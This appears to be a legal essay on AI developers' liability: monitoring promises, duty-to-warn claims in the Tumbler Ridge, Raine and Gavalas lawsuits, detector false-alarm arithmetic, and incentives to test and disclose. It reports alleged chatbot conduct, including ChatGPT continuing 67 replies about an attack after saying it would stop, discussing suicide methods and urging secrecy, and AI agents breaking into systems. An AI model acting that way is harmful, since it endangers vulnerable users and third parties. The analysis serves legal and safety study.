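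A report of even one wrong dose would make the claim stronger. The Napster injunction required the company to keep searching its whole index for works their owners had already identified, and *Glawischnig-Piesczek* allows a national court to order the removal of every copy of a post already found unlawful. If a hospital had reported a wrong dose for one kidney patient, the developer would find it hard to justify not using the best available model to look for the same fault in every version of the program.

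### Published promises to monitor

Under the reasoning in *Arbor Drugs*, a developer that publishes a definite enough safety policy could have a duty that the law would not otherwise recognise.

Suppose a developer announces that a person reviews every serious hacking alert within 24 hours. On Monday its monitor flags a user preparing to attack a hospital's network. Nobody opens the alert, and on Friday the attack shuts down the intensive care unit and a patient dies. The family can argue that the developer undertook to review such alerts and did so carelessly. Their claim would be much weaker if the monitor had been running properly and had missed the user, because the developer promised only to review alerts.

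Even the stronger claim could fail. The patient had probably never heard of the policy, and the developer's failure left the hospital no worse off than if the developer had never monitored anyone. The family would need to show that somebody relied on the promise, perhaps that the hospital chose cheaper defences because of it. The Michigan judges discussed reliance only in connection with the fraud and consumer-protection claims, but other courts may also require it for negligence. A hospital that bought the dosing program because the developer advertised checks by its most advanced model could prove reliance much more easily.

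The promise also has to cover the danger that caused the harm. A policy of screening for biological weapons does not cover wrong doses, and a policy that a company "may" review alerts does not commit it to much. Developers could also follow the advice Brushwood gave to pharmacies and state plainly what their monitoring leaves out.

Broad public assurances are riskier. Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, told users it would ban people who sent harassing messages and reveal their identities. Families who sued the company alleged that it never did. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims that the app was defective but not their claims that Yolo had misrepresented what it would do. Yolo could therefore be liable for falsely promising to unmask harassers even though it had no general duty to unmask them.

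English judges would probably give less weight to a promise that the injured person did not rely on. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024), police officers put up a warning sign at an icy stretch of road and took it away when they left. A driver died there shortly afterwards. The UK Supreme Court held that the police owed him no duty, because they had not made the road more dangerous than they found it and he had not relied on them. An English patient would therefore have a stronger claim if they could show that the hospital chose the dosing program because of what the developer had said about its testing.

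## Chatbot conversations that signal violence or suicide

American therapists who learn that a patient is dangerous can acquire a duty to protect strangers, even if they never promised to. Plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits are now asking courts to treat AI developers in much the same way when people tell a chatbot that they want to kill others or themselves.

### What therapists owe to strangers

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, said in treatment that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. As Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, his doctors thought he needed to be confined and told the campus police, who let him go because he seemed rational and promised to avoid her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

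Her parents sued the university. Under American law, people ordinarily have no duty to stop others from doing harm, but in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapists and their patients. A therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist may have to warn the victim or tell the police, and sometimes do more.

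The words "should determine" mean that a therapist can be liable for missing signs that a competent colleague would have recognised. If courts applied the same words to AI developers, developers would be expected to notice more as detection improved. But a claimant would first have to prove that a special relationship existed, and better detection would not create one.

States have since adopted different versions of the rule. By Lior's count, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit them to disclose a threat but don't require it, and four have no such rule. California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Since 2013, therapists there have been able to satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Courts also disagree about victims whom the patient has not named. Some require only that the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer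 connection between the threat and the person who was hurt.

A chatbot's developer resembles a therapist in some ways. Users confide in the chatbot, and the developer can read what they write and close their accounts. But the developer has not agreed to treat anyone, most of its staff are not clinicians, and it may have hundreds of millions of users. Lior thinks the *Tarasoff* duty can extend to new relationships of this kind, within limits that depend on the relationship and on how reliable the developer's information is.

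### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a lawsuit alleging that the company's automated systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI did not tell the police. According to Lior, the company said the conversations did not meet its threshold for reporting them, which was evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

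Seven victims or their families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that thirty people who had been at the school followed in September, and that the province sued OpenAI the same month. There were 41 lawsuits by 8 December, and no court had tested any of their allegations, according to McIntyre (2026) in *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT*.

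The September complaints allege that OpenAI's own investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police. They also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team was not involved in the decision and that public relations played no part in it. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

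If the investigators did make that recommendation, it would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of a serious danger. It would not prove carelessness, since a manager can have good reasons to disagree with an investigator. But the complaints also accuse the company of treating deaths as "an acceptable cost of protecting the corporate brand" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). A jury that believed this might award punitive damages.

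OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University suit, which Law360 reported, would only partly apply to Tumbler Ridge. The company could hardly say that it had no way of knowing about the danger, because it had flagged, reviewed and closed the account. It could still make its argument about duty, that having alarming information about a customer does not make a company the customer's therapist.

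OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes its argument that the shooting involves local "law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". Where the cases are tried could affect the result, because *Tarasoff* is a Californian decision and does not bind a Canadian court. The list also suggests a possible defence on causation, since each of those institutions might have had a chance to prevent the shooting.

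The latest ruling concerns secrecy and does not decide the question of duty. On 3 December Judge Corley, of the federal court in San Francisco, refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs sealed but allowed narrow redactions, including of advice about weapons. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge called ChatGPT's responses to a troubled person who said she was a minor "a central issue in these cases".

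The court released the logs five days later as part of a complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant. McIntyre describes the complaint's allegations. In December 2024, Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT for stories about torturing and killing fictional characters. By May 2025, she was discussing an attack on a shopping mall in Edmonton and asking about its security. ChatGPT refused and said it was ending the conversation, but then produced 67 more replies in the same thread, including some about how the police might respond to a shooting. Days later, she described a plan to attack a building in Calgary. Stacey also alleges that ChatGPT helped her repair the gun she used.

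That last allegation could matter more than the failure to call the police. If a claimant can prove that OpenAI's product helped to prepare the weapon, they can argue that the company itself increased the danger, and the general duty of care may then apply without any special relationship. A claim based only on OpenAI's failure to warn somebody needs an exception to the ordinary rule, such as *Tarasoff*.

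The claim about warning is also difficult because the May 2025 conversations that McIntyre describes concerned places hundreds of kilometres from Tumbler Ridge, so they would not have identified the people who died. This would be a serious objection if warning the victims were the only useful step, but OpenAI could have given the user's details to the police, who would not have needed to know whom she might shoot. Requiring an identifiable victim is still useful because it excludes vague threats and limits how many people can sue.

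A lawsuit over stalking fits the Californian rule better on this point. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports a woman's allegation that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but did not warn anyone named in his chat logs. OpenAI had allegedly flagged his account earlier for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. If the logs named her, she was as easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff.

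The Tumbler Ridge claimants would also have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented the shooting in February 2026. Police might have visited Van Rootselaar and found no grounds to act. In Poddar's case, the campus police heard about the threat but released him.

### Two suicides and the flags that preceded them

Jonathan Gavalas, who lived in Florida, killed himself in October 2025. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had formed what amounted to a romantic relationship with his son and encouraged him to die so that they could "be together". The complaint in *Gavalas v. Google*, as Lior describes it, alleges that Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but that Google never restricted it, even after he uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying.

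A court would need to know what triggered the thirty-eight flags to judge how much they prove. "Sensitive content" may be a broad category, and one long conversation can trigger the same detector repeatedly without adding much new information. A novelist writing a violent book might trigger as many flags. If the complaint describes them accurately, the photographs and the video are stronger evidence of danger than the number of flags.

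The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) concerns Adam Raine, a Californian who died in April 2025, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, offered to draft a suicide note and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. They say he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, and that ChatGPT recognised a medical emergency but carried on the conversation. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it.

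OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that he had shown signs of being at risk for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI can cite those messages as evidence that its safeguards were working, but his parents' lawyers will ask why nothing further happened, since a system that told a boy to seek help that many times had presumably detected that he needed it.

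In both cases the person in danger was the user, whom the company could identify. The families can also rely on the ordinary duty that a company owes to people who use its product, so they need *Tarasoff* mainly to argue that the company should have told somebody else. Parents are the natural people to tell about a 16-year-old, but an adult may have good reasons for not wanting relatives to know. Lior suggests that even adults might name an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot. This would respect privacy better than calling the police, although the people most at risk might not name anyone.

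### A duty limited to reviewed conversations

In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior recommends a duty that would arise only after an AI system had flagged a user's behaviour and people had reviewed it. The developer would then have to take reasonable steps, such as restricting the account or alerting the authorities. The duty could apply at first to the most serious and credible threats. Lior does not propose that developers search everyone's conversations for danger.

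The duty is attractive partly because courts would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product or whether its design is defective. They would ask what the company knew and whether it responded reasonably. Most large developers already flag conversations, so the duty would mainly affect what they do next. OpenAI says it now notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That threshold is narrower than the one in *Tarasoff*, which requires a serious danger but not an imminent one. OpenAI published the statement after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so it cannot be a voluntary undertaking towards the people who died there, though later victims might rely on it.

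Lior also argues that a duty to warn is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists. A therapist has to break a promise of confidentiality to warn a victim, while AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality, and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT.

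This argument is only partly convincing. It shows that fewer laws restrict warnings, but people can have a strong interest in privacy that the law does not yet protect. They ask chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and legal problems. If they believe that a dark remark may lead to a police visit, some will stop making such remarks to the chatbot and will not make them to anyone else. A person thinking about suicide could then lose a source of encouragement to seek help. Therapists raised similar worries about *Tarasoff*, even though a therapist knows the patient well enough to explain what would lead to a warning.

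Lior accepts that an overly broad duty could encourage companies to watch their users more closely and allow governments to obtain and misuse what the companies find. Limiting the duty to flagged conversations reduces that danger, and Lior expects developers would respond by making conversations inaccessible to staff unless a classifier flagged them. But the classifier would still have to process every conversation, so the privacy of ordinary users would depend on how often it made mistakes and on whether the company or a government later widened the list of subjects it looked for.

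Another objection is that a company might stop monitoring to avoid learning anything that would create a duty. Lior thinks courts would reject such wilful blindness, given the evidence that serious harm is already happening. But a developer could avoid the narrow version of the duty more easily, by keeping its automated flags, which help it to refuse dangerous requests, and employing nobody to read them. Lior treats *Gavalas* as a compelling case for a duty. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged the account, but Lior's summary of it does not mention anyone reviewing the flags. If nobody did, the narrow duty would not have arisen.

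Courts could close that gap by applying constructive knowledge, which would treat a company as if it had read the flags that a reasonable company would have read, but this would make the duty wider than the one Lior recommends. A court would then have to decide how many flags a reasonable company would read, which depends heavily on how many are false alarms.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a developer has a billion users, of whom 100 will plan serious violence this year. Its detector flags 99% of them, but it also flags 0.1% of the other users, or about a million people, so only about one flag in 10,000 is correct. If a newer model cuts the false-positive rate to 0.001%, there are about 10,000 false alarms and roughly one flag in 100 is correct.

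Now suppose a trained reviewer spends half an hour on each flag, at a cost of $30, and either clears the user or reports them to the police. The reviewers report 90% of the flagged users who are planning violence and 1% of those who aren't.

| | Older detector (0.1%) | Newer detector (0.001%) |
|---|---|---|
| People planning violence whom it flags | 99 | 99 |
| Other people whom it flags | About 1,000,000 | About 10,000 |
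| Cost of reviewing the flags | About $30 million | About $300,000 |
| People planning violence whom reviewers report | 89 | 89 |
| Other people whom reviewers report | About 10,000 | About 100 |

Even with the older detector, the cost of reviewing is a smaller problem than the harm to people wrongly reported. If the police prevent one in ten of the attacks that the company's reports concern, they prevent about nine, and the reviewing costs around $3.4 million for each. A jury would probably think that an attack on a school does far more harm than that. But for every attack prevented, the company would also report about 1,100 people who were planning nothing, compared with about 11 with the newer detector. Some of them would get a visit from armed police, and some would lose a job or their families' trust.

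A court could reasonably decide that the older detector did not justify a duty to report and that the newer one did. The users would be no more dangerous than before, and the developer would know no more about any of them until it ran the detector. The better model would have raised the standard of care because reporting would now do less harm to innocent people. A developer that had the newer detector but kept using the older one would be in a difficult position whether or not it reported the users it flagged.

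The same calculation gives a better result for a suicide-risk detector if more users are at risk. Suppose a million of the billion users are in serious danger of suicide. Even the older detector would catch 990,000 of them and wrongly flag about 999,000 others, so almost half its flags would be right. Developers can also respond to these flags more gently, such as by offering to call a helpline or contacting someone the user has chosen. They may therefore have to act on suicide risk with weaker technology than they would need for violence, even though both are hard to predict.

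Nobody has shown that a detector of violent plans can reach a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The newer of Anthropic's two misuse classifier systems refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which is 50 times that rate and is measured per exchange rather than per user. A user who sends thousands of messages a year gives a detector thousands of chances to make a mistake. Even a detector that checked every user only once a day and wrongly flagged 0.001% of them each time would raise about 3.6 million false alarms a year.

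Its success rate would also be very hard to measure. A pharmacist can look up the right dose when a model flags a wrong one, but nobody can look up whether a particular user would have attacked a school. Most people who write about violence never commit any, and if the police do prevent an attack, the alarm may look false afterwards. Lior notes that even trained psychotherapists struggle to show that they can predict violence accurately. An AI company's moderators have less training and usually see only the text of the conversations.

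A more capable model could still interpret that text better. It could compare months of conversations and detect when someone moves from inventing characters to asking about security at a real shopping mall, as Van Rootselaar allegedly did. It might recognise a banned user who returns under another account. But whether a person acts depends partly on facts outside the conversations, such as whether there is a gun in the house or a friend who visits, so a model that interprets text better would not necessarily predict violence much better.

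Developers can take many useful steps without making that prediction. A chatbot that refuses to discuss an attack does little harm if the user turns out to be a novelist. Suspending the user's account does more harm, and calling the police does more still, so each step needs stronger evidence than the one before. In the conversations of May 2025, ChatGPT allegedly replied another 67 times after it had recognised that it should stop talking about an attack on the mall. This may be the most damaging allegation about those conversations, because refusing to continue is the step that needs the least evidence.

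## How a rising standard affects testing and disclosure

A developer that runs a better detector finds more dangerous users and more flaws in its products, and claimants can later use each finding against it. If the law requires more of companies that know more, some may prefer not to find out. The judges in *Baker* saw this problem in the knitting factories. How serious it is depends mostly on how courts treat companies that didn't investigate.

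### When testing pays

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A test costs $1 million and always finds the flaw, and a fix costs $30 million. A company that tests and fixes any flaw it finds will spend $7 million on average ($1 million on the test, plus a 20% chance of a $30 million fix) and prevent $20 million of expected harm, so a reasonable company would test.

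Now suppose the company cares only about its own costs, and courts hold it liable only for flaws it actually knew about. If it tests and finds the flaw, it will pay $30 million for the fix to avoid paying $100 million in damages. Testing therefore costs it $7 million on average, while not testing costs it nothing. So the company doesn't test, and the public bears the risk.

The result can change if courts also make the company pay for flaws it should have known about (constructive knowledge). Let *d* be the probability that the company has to pay if an undiscovered flaw causes harm. Without a test, it expects to pay *d* × $20 million. It will test if this is more than $7 million, or when *d* is above 0.35.

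| Chance of paying for an undiscovered flaw (*d*) | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $7 million | No |
| 0.2 | $4 million | $7 million | No |
| 0.5 | $10 million | $7 million | Yes |
| 1 | $20 million | $7 million | Yes |

A *d* of 0.35 is harder to reach than it may sound, because claimants must trace the harm to the model, prove that a reasonable company would have tested it, and prove that the test would have led to a fix in time. If they have a 70% chance at each of these three steps, *d* is only about 0.34, which is just too low for the company to test.

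A higher standard of care can therefore make a company more or less likely to test. If courts expect the owner of a very capable model to have found more flaws, *d* rises and the company has more reason to test. The hospital patient is asking for this kind of rule. But if courts only demand more from companies that have already found a flaw, testing becomes more expensive while not testing costs the same as before. If a company that knows of the flaw must make a $60 million fix instead of a $30 million one, testing costs $13 million on average, and *d* has to exceed 0.65.

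Making the test cheaper does little to encourage testing, because $6 million of the original $7 million is the expected cost of the fix. Even if the test were free, the company would run it only if *d* were above 0.3. If a capable model cut the cost of the fix to $5 million, the test and any fix would together cost $2 million on average, and a *d* of just over 0.1 would be enough. A model that writes good repairs may therefore encourage testing more than one that only finds flaws.

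*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) concludes that negligence law gives companies the right incentive to investigate if it requires a reasonable investigation, or if it judges their precautions as though they had made one. Other versions of negligence law can lead to too much investigation or too little. Strict liability, shown in the last row of the table, also gives the right incentive, because the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the flaw. But this works only if the company actually pays, and people injured by toxic products have often been unable to make companies pay.

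### The example of toxic products

Someone exposed to a toxic chemical may develop cancer decades later, when there are many other possible causes. To sue the manufacturer, they need research linking the chemical to the disease. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that this requirement rewards manufacturers for not doing the research. Manufacturers are best able to do it, so if they don't, there will probably be no evidence against them, whereas doing it may produce the evidence claimants need. Even an exemplary testing programme doesn't reliably protect a manufacturer in court.

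The legal scholar Margaret Berger reached a similar conclusion the same year. Ramakrishnan quotes her explanation of why a company might rationally decide that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose".

Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. We would expect this if the argument were right, but the figure doesn't show how much of the gap is due to liability. Wagner also blamed markets and weak regulation, and said that nobody seemed to have studied how liability rules affect testing for delayed harms.

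The argument applies less well to the hospital's dosing program. Wagner makes an exception for harms that appear soon after exposure, because their cause is usually much easier to prove. A patient who receives twice the safe dose may fall ill within hours. Software is also easier to test than chemicals. According to a calculation that Wagner quotes, researchers would need six million rodents, half of them exposed to a chemical, to show with 95% confidence that it causes cancer in fewer than one in a million of them. Both the developer and the patient's expert can run the program on three million invented patients without harming anyone.

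Other AI harms are more like toxic exposure. A suicide can have many causes, as OpenAI argues in *Raine*. In Ramakrishnan's example, criminals carry out a cyberattack using a model that anyone can download, and the victims may never be able to show which model it was. If the developer had kept the model on its own computers, the victims might have been able to identify it from the developer's logs. Causation is therefore harder to prove when the developer chooses the riskier kind of release, which gives the developer a selfish reason to choose it. Negligence law partly corrects this incentive, because a jury may find the riskier release careless in itself. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability has no such correction.

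### Jurors and companies that weigh safety against cost

A company that tests and then decides against a repair also risks a larger punitive award if jurors learn that it weighed safety against cost. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers suffered severe burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) attributes the award partly to the company's analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. Applying the Hand formula requires this kind of comparison, but jurors may see it as putting a price on people's lives.

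Viscusi tested this on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident and decided whether the manufacturer should pay punitive damages. In some versions the manufacturer had analysed the risk, and in others it had not. The analyses also differed, for example in the monetary value the company assigned to saving a life.

Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, and Viscusi writes in his summary of the working paper that analyses made them more frequent. Companies that assigned a higher value to life, as government agencies do, received larger penalties. Viscusi attributes this to jurors using the company's figure as a starting point for the award. A company that valued a life at $4 million would be taking safety more seriously than one that used $1 million, but it would also give jurors a higher starting point.

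Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, although the size of the awards depended on how lawyers presented the analysis. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi, 2000) found that state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than jurors, who made especially large mistakes about harms that were very unlikely but very costly. This matters for AI because catastrophic risks are of that kind.

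The psychologist Robert MacCoun was not surprised by the main result. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, he recalls the controversy over the Ford Pinto, for which Ford had rejected an $11 safety change after comparing costs and benefits. Real jurors deliberate together, unlike Viscusi's participants, but that probably doesn't make the problem smaller. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson reviews a book of about twenty such experiments, whose main findings include that deliberation makes awards larger and less predictable.

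More importantly for AI developers, the experiment concerned companies that had considered a safety improvement and decided against it, so it gives no direct evidence about a company that finds a flaw and fixes it. In real cases, it also isn't always clear whether jurors are punishing a company's analysis or its decision. Viscusi discusses a $250 million punitive award against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old boy, who was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened in a collision. A better latch would have cost 50 cents per van plus $100,000 for new tooling, but Chrysler thought the existing latch posed no significant risk.

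If Chrysler had made a million of the vans, the better latch would have cost $600,000 altogether. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) recommends valuing a life at $9.1 million, the figure American transport policy then used. At that value, the latch would have been worthwhile if it had at least a 7% chance of saving one life. The jurors may simply have thought Chrysler made the wrong decision.

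In a 2015 article, Viscusi also links the courts' hostility to these analyses with the lack of systematic thinking about safety at General Motors, which had to recall cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014. One company's failure is weak evidence for that link, especially since he also says that regulatory penalties were too low.

The danger from juries is greatest when a company finds a flaw that it can only partly fix. Suppose the $30 million fix in the earlier example works three times out of four. Testing still costs $7 million on average, but it reduces expected harm by $15 million, to $5 million, so it is well worth doing. A court that applied the Hand formula correctly would not hold the company liable for the remaining harm. But if a jury is certain to do so because the company's records show that it knew about the flaw, testing costs the company $12 million in total, and a selfish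 company will test only if *d* exceeds 0.6. If the jury also triples the damages as punishment, the total rises to $22 million. The company would expect to pay only $20 million if it never tested and always lost, so no value of *d* would make a selfish company test.

There is little direct evidence on how jurors would treat an AI developer's testing. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the blame for accidents involving generative AI, but did not vary how much testing the company had done. About 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI system itself. When told that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, many of them moved some of that blame to the victim or the user, instead of moving it all to the company running the system.

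This could weaken the incentive to test. If jurors put 30% of the blame on other people and the company pays only its own share, the company in the original example expects to pay *d* × $14 million for not testing. It then tests only if *d* is above 0.5.

### When a company reveals what its model can do

A company that does test has to decide how much to tell the public. Suppose a developer learns that its new model is excellent at finding errors in medical software. Announcing this would bring in $40 million of sales and trust from customers and officials worth $5 million. It would also avoid a 10% chance of a $100 million penalty for concealment, worth another $10 million. But after the announcement, courts would expect the company to use the model on all its own medical products, which would cost $45 million. The announcement is worth $55 million, more than the extra care would cost, so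 the company makes it. If the extra care cost $70 million, the company would keep quiet.

The same company may decide differently about a purely dangerous ability, such as helping people make pathogens. There are no sales to gain, so disclosure is worth only $15 million. If disclosure would lead to $30 million of extra safeguards, a selfish company stays silent unless the chance of a penalty is above 25%. Companies therefore have more reason to announce abilities that customers want than abilities that are only dangerous. Skill at finding software vulnerabilities is dangerous but also useful, which may help explain why Anthropic announced it so prominently.

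Secrecy saves the company money only while it lasts. Employees may talk, and claimants can demand internal documents once they sue. If there is a 60% chance that the pathogen-making ability will become known anyway and the company will then have to add the safeguards, keeping quiet saves an average of only $12 million. That is less than the $15 million that disclosure is worth, so the company discloses.

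Customers may also draw conclusions from silence. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When testing is free and disclosure is voluntary, sellers with good results publish them. Buyers then suspect the silent sellers, so those with middling results publish too. But if the law makes sellers publish whatever they find, buyers can assume that a silent seller hasn't tested, rather than that it is hiding bad results.

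Testing costs money, and buyers can't tell whether a silent company has no results or bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that under these conditions companies learn more about their products if they are free to hide bad results than if they must disclose them.

Suppose half of all products are safe and half are risky. A product earns $9 million if buyers know it is safe, $1 million if they know it is risky, and $4 million if they know nobody has tested it. If companies must disclose test results, a company that tests earns $5 million on average, and one that doesn't earns $4 million. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that some silent companies are hiding bad results, so a silent company might earn $3 million. A company that tests can then disclose a good result and earn $9 million or hide a bad one and earn $3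 million, for an average of $6 million, while one that doesn't test earns $3 million. The test is therefore worth $1 million to the company under the mandatory rule and $3 million under the voluntary one, so a company would pay $2 million for it only under the voluntary rule.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure tells buyers about the risks that companies have found, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to test more and so produces more favorable results. They reach the same conclusion for companies subject to negligence law. Under strict liability the two rules have the same effect, because buyers who know they will receive full compensation don't need to know the risk.

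Their model doesn't include a standard of care that rises with knowledge. They assume that a company chooses its precautions before it learns how harmful its product is, and that the court's standard doesn't depend on what the company learns. If the standard did rise with knowledge, a company that discovered more harm would have to take more care, so it would have less reason to test under either rule. They also assume that the people at risk are the customers. Someone whose hospital is attacked by a criminal using an AI model never bought that AI model, so the developer doesn't lose a sale to that person by staying silent.

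### What AI developers' experience can show

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to stay ignorant of risks is an unusually serious problem for AI. Regulators can demand tests or reports from manufacturers of cars and chemicals, which partly offsets that incentive. Society also relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models, because they have most of the expertise. He thinks strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence that a company knew of a danger would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

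His statement that AI developers face no comparable regulation is too strong. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them, and California's statute requires incident reports. He also relies on incentives and on what happened in other industries, rather than on evidence that an AI developer has cut back its testing for fear of being sued. Three events in the autumn of 2026 are relevant to the question but don't settle it.

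On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. This shows that lawyers will use a company's candour against it, but not that candour makes a company more likely to lose or that the nonprofits would not have sued if the executives had said nothing. An executive's opinion about where AI is heading is also different from a test result, and a company could become more careful about voicing such opinions without hiding its test results.

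On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. Another developer might take this as a reason to keep its own incidents quiet, even though the Commission had good reason to investigate the break-ins however it heard about them, and the companies whose systems the agents entered could have reported them. Knowing whether disclosure made things worse for Anthropic and OpenAI would require comparing them with a company that hid a similar incident and got caught.

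The third event concerns the people who do the testing. The Associated Press reported that on 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to the evaluator was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

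This dispute is weak evidence about liability, because a company can have many reasons to control sensitive information. But it shows a limit of the calculations above, which treat a company as one person who both finds a danger and decides whether to reveal it. In a real company, different people usually do these two things. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, outsiders may learn less about dangers even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct.

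### Reasons to test and to speak

Developers also have strong reasons to test their models and disclose the results, because they compete by advertising what their models can do. That advertising may later help claimants. For example, after announcing its vulnerability-finding model, Anthropic would find it hard to argue in court that it had no good means of finding software flaws. At the present level of legal risk, the benefits of advertising a useful ability seem to outweigh the burden of the extra care that courts might demand, but a much stricter standard could change that.

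Testing can also be a defence. Ramakrishnan notes that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following or exceeding best practice gives them some protection in court. Lawyers cannot make this argument under strict liability.

Both sides in *Raine* rely on OpenAI's testing. The family alleges that the company "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week" to release its model GPT-4o ahead of a Google product. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed, citing a safety scorecard on its website. These arguments give a developer no reason to think that testing less would reduce its legal risk, since the family is using the alleged lack of testing as evidence of carelessness.

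But this kind of defence favours published tests that the model passes, because an unusual test that reveals a new danger may mainly help the other side in court. A developer worried about liability might therefore run many familiar tests and few exploratory ones. Its testing record would look impressive, but the tests could still miss behaviour like Mythos 5's in the security exercises.

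## Rules that could keep testing and disclosure worthwhile

A legislature that wants developers to keep looking for dangers can require them to test, protect them when they find a danger, or increase their liability for failing to look. The three American states with laws on the most capable models mostly require developers to publish what they do.

### State laws on frontier models

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, puts its main obligations on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The state's attorney general can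 seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

Two other states have copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires a framework from 1 January 2028. Both raise the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations.

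These laws list the subjects that a framework must cover but let each company decide which tests to run and how much risk is too much, so none of them sets a standard of care in the ordinary sense. The text on the New York State Senate site repeats California's statement about due care, again only as a finding. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so an injured person can still sue for negligence and offer a company's violation of its own framework as evidence.

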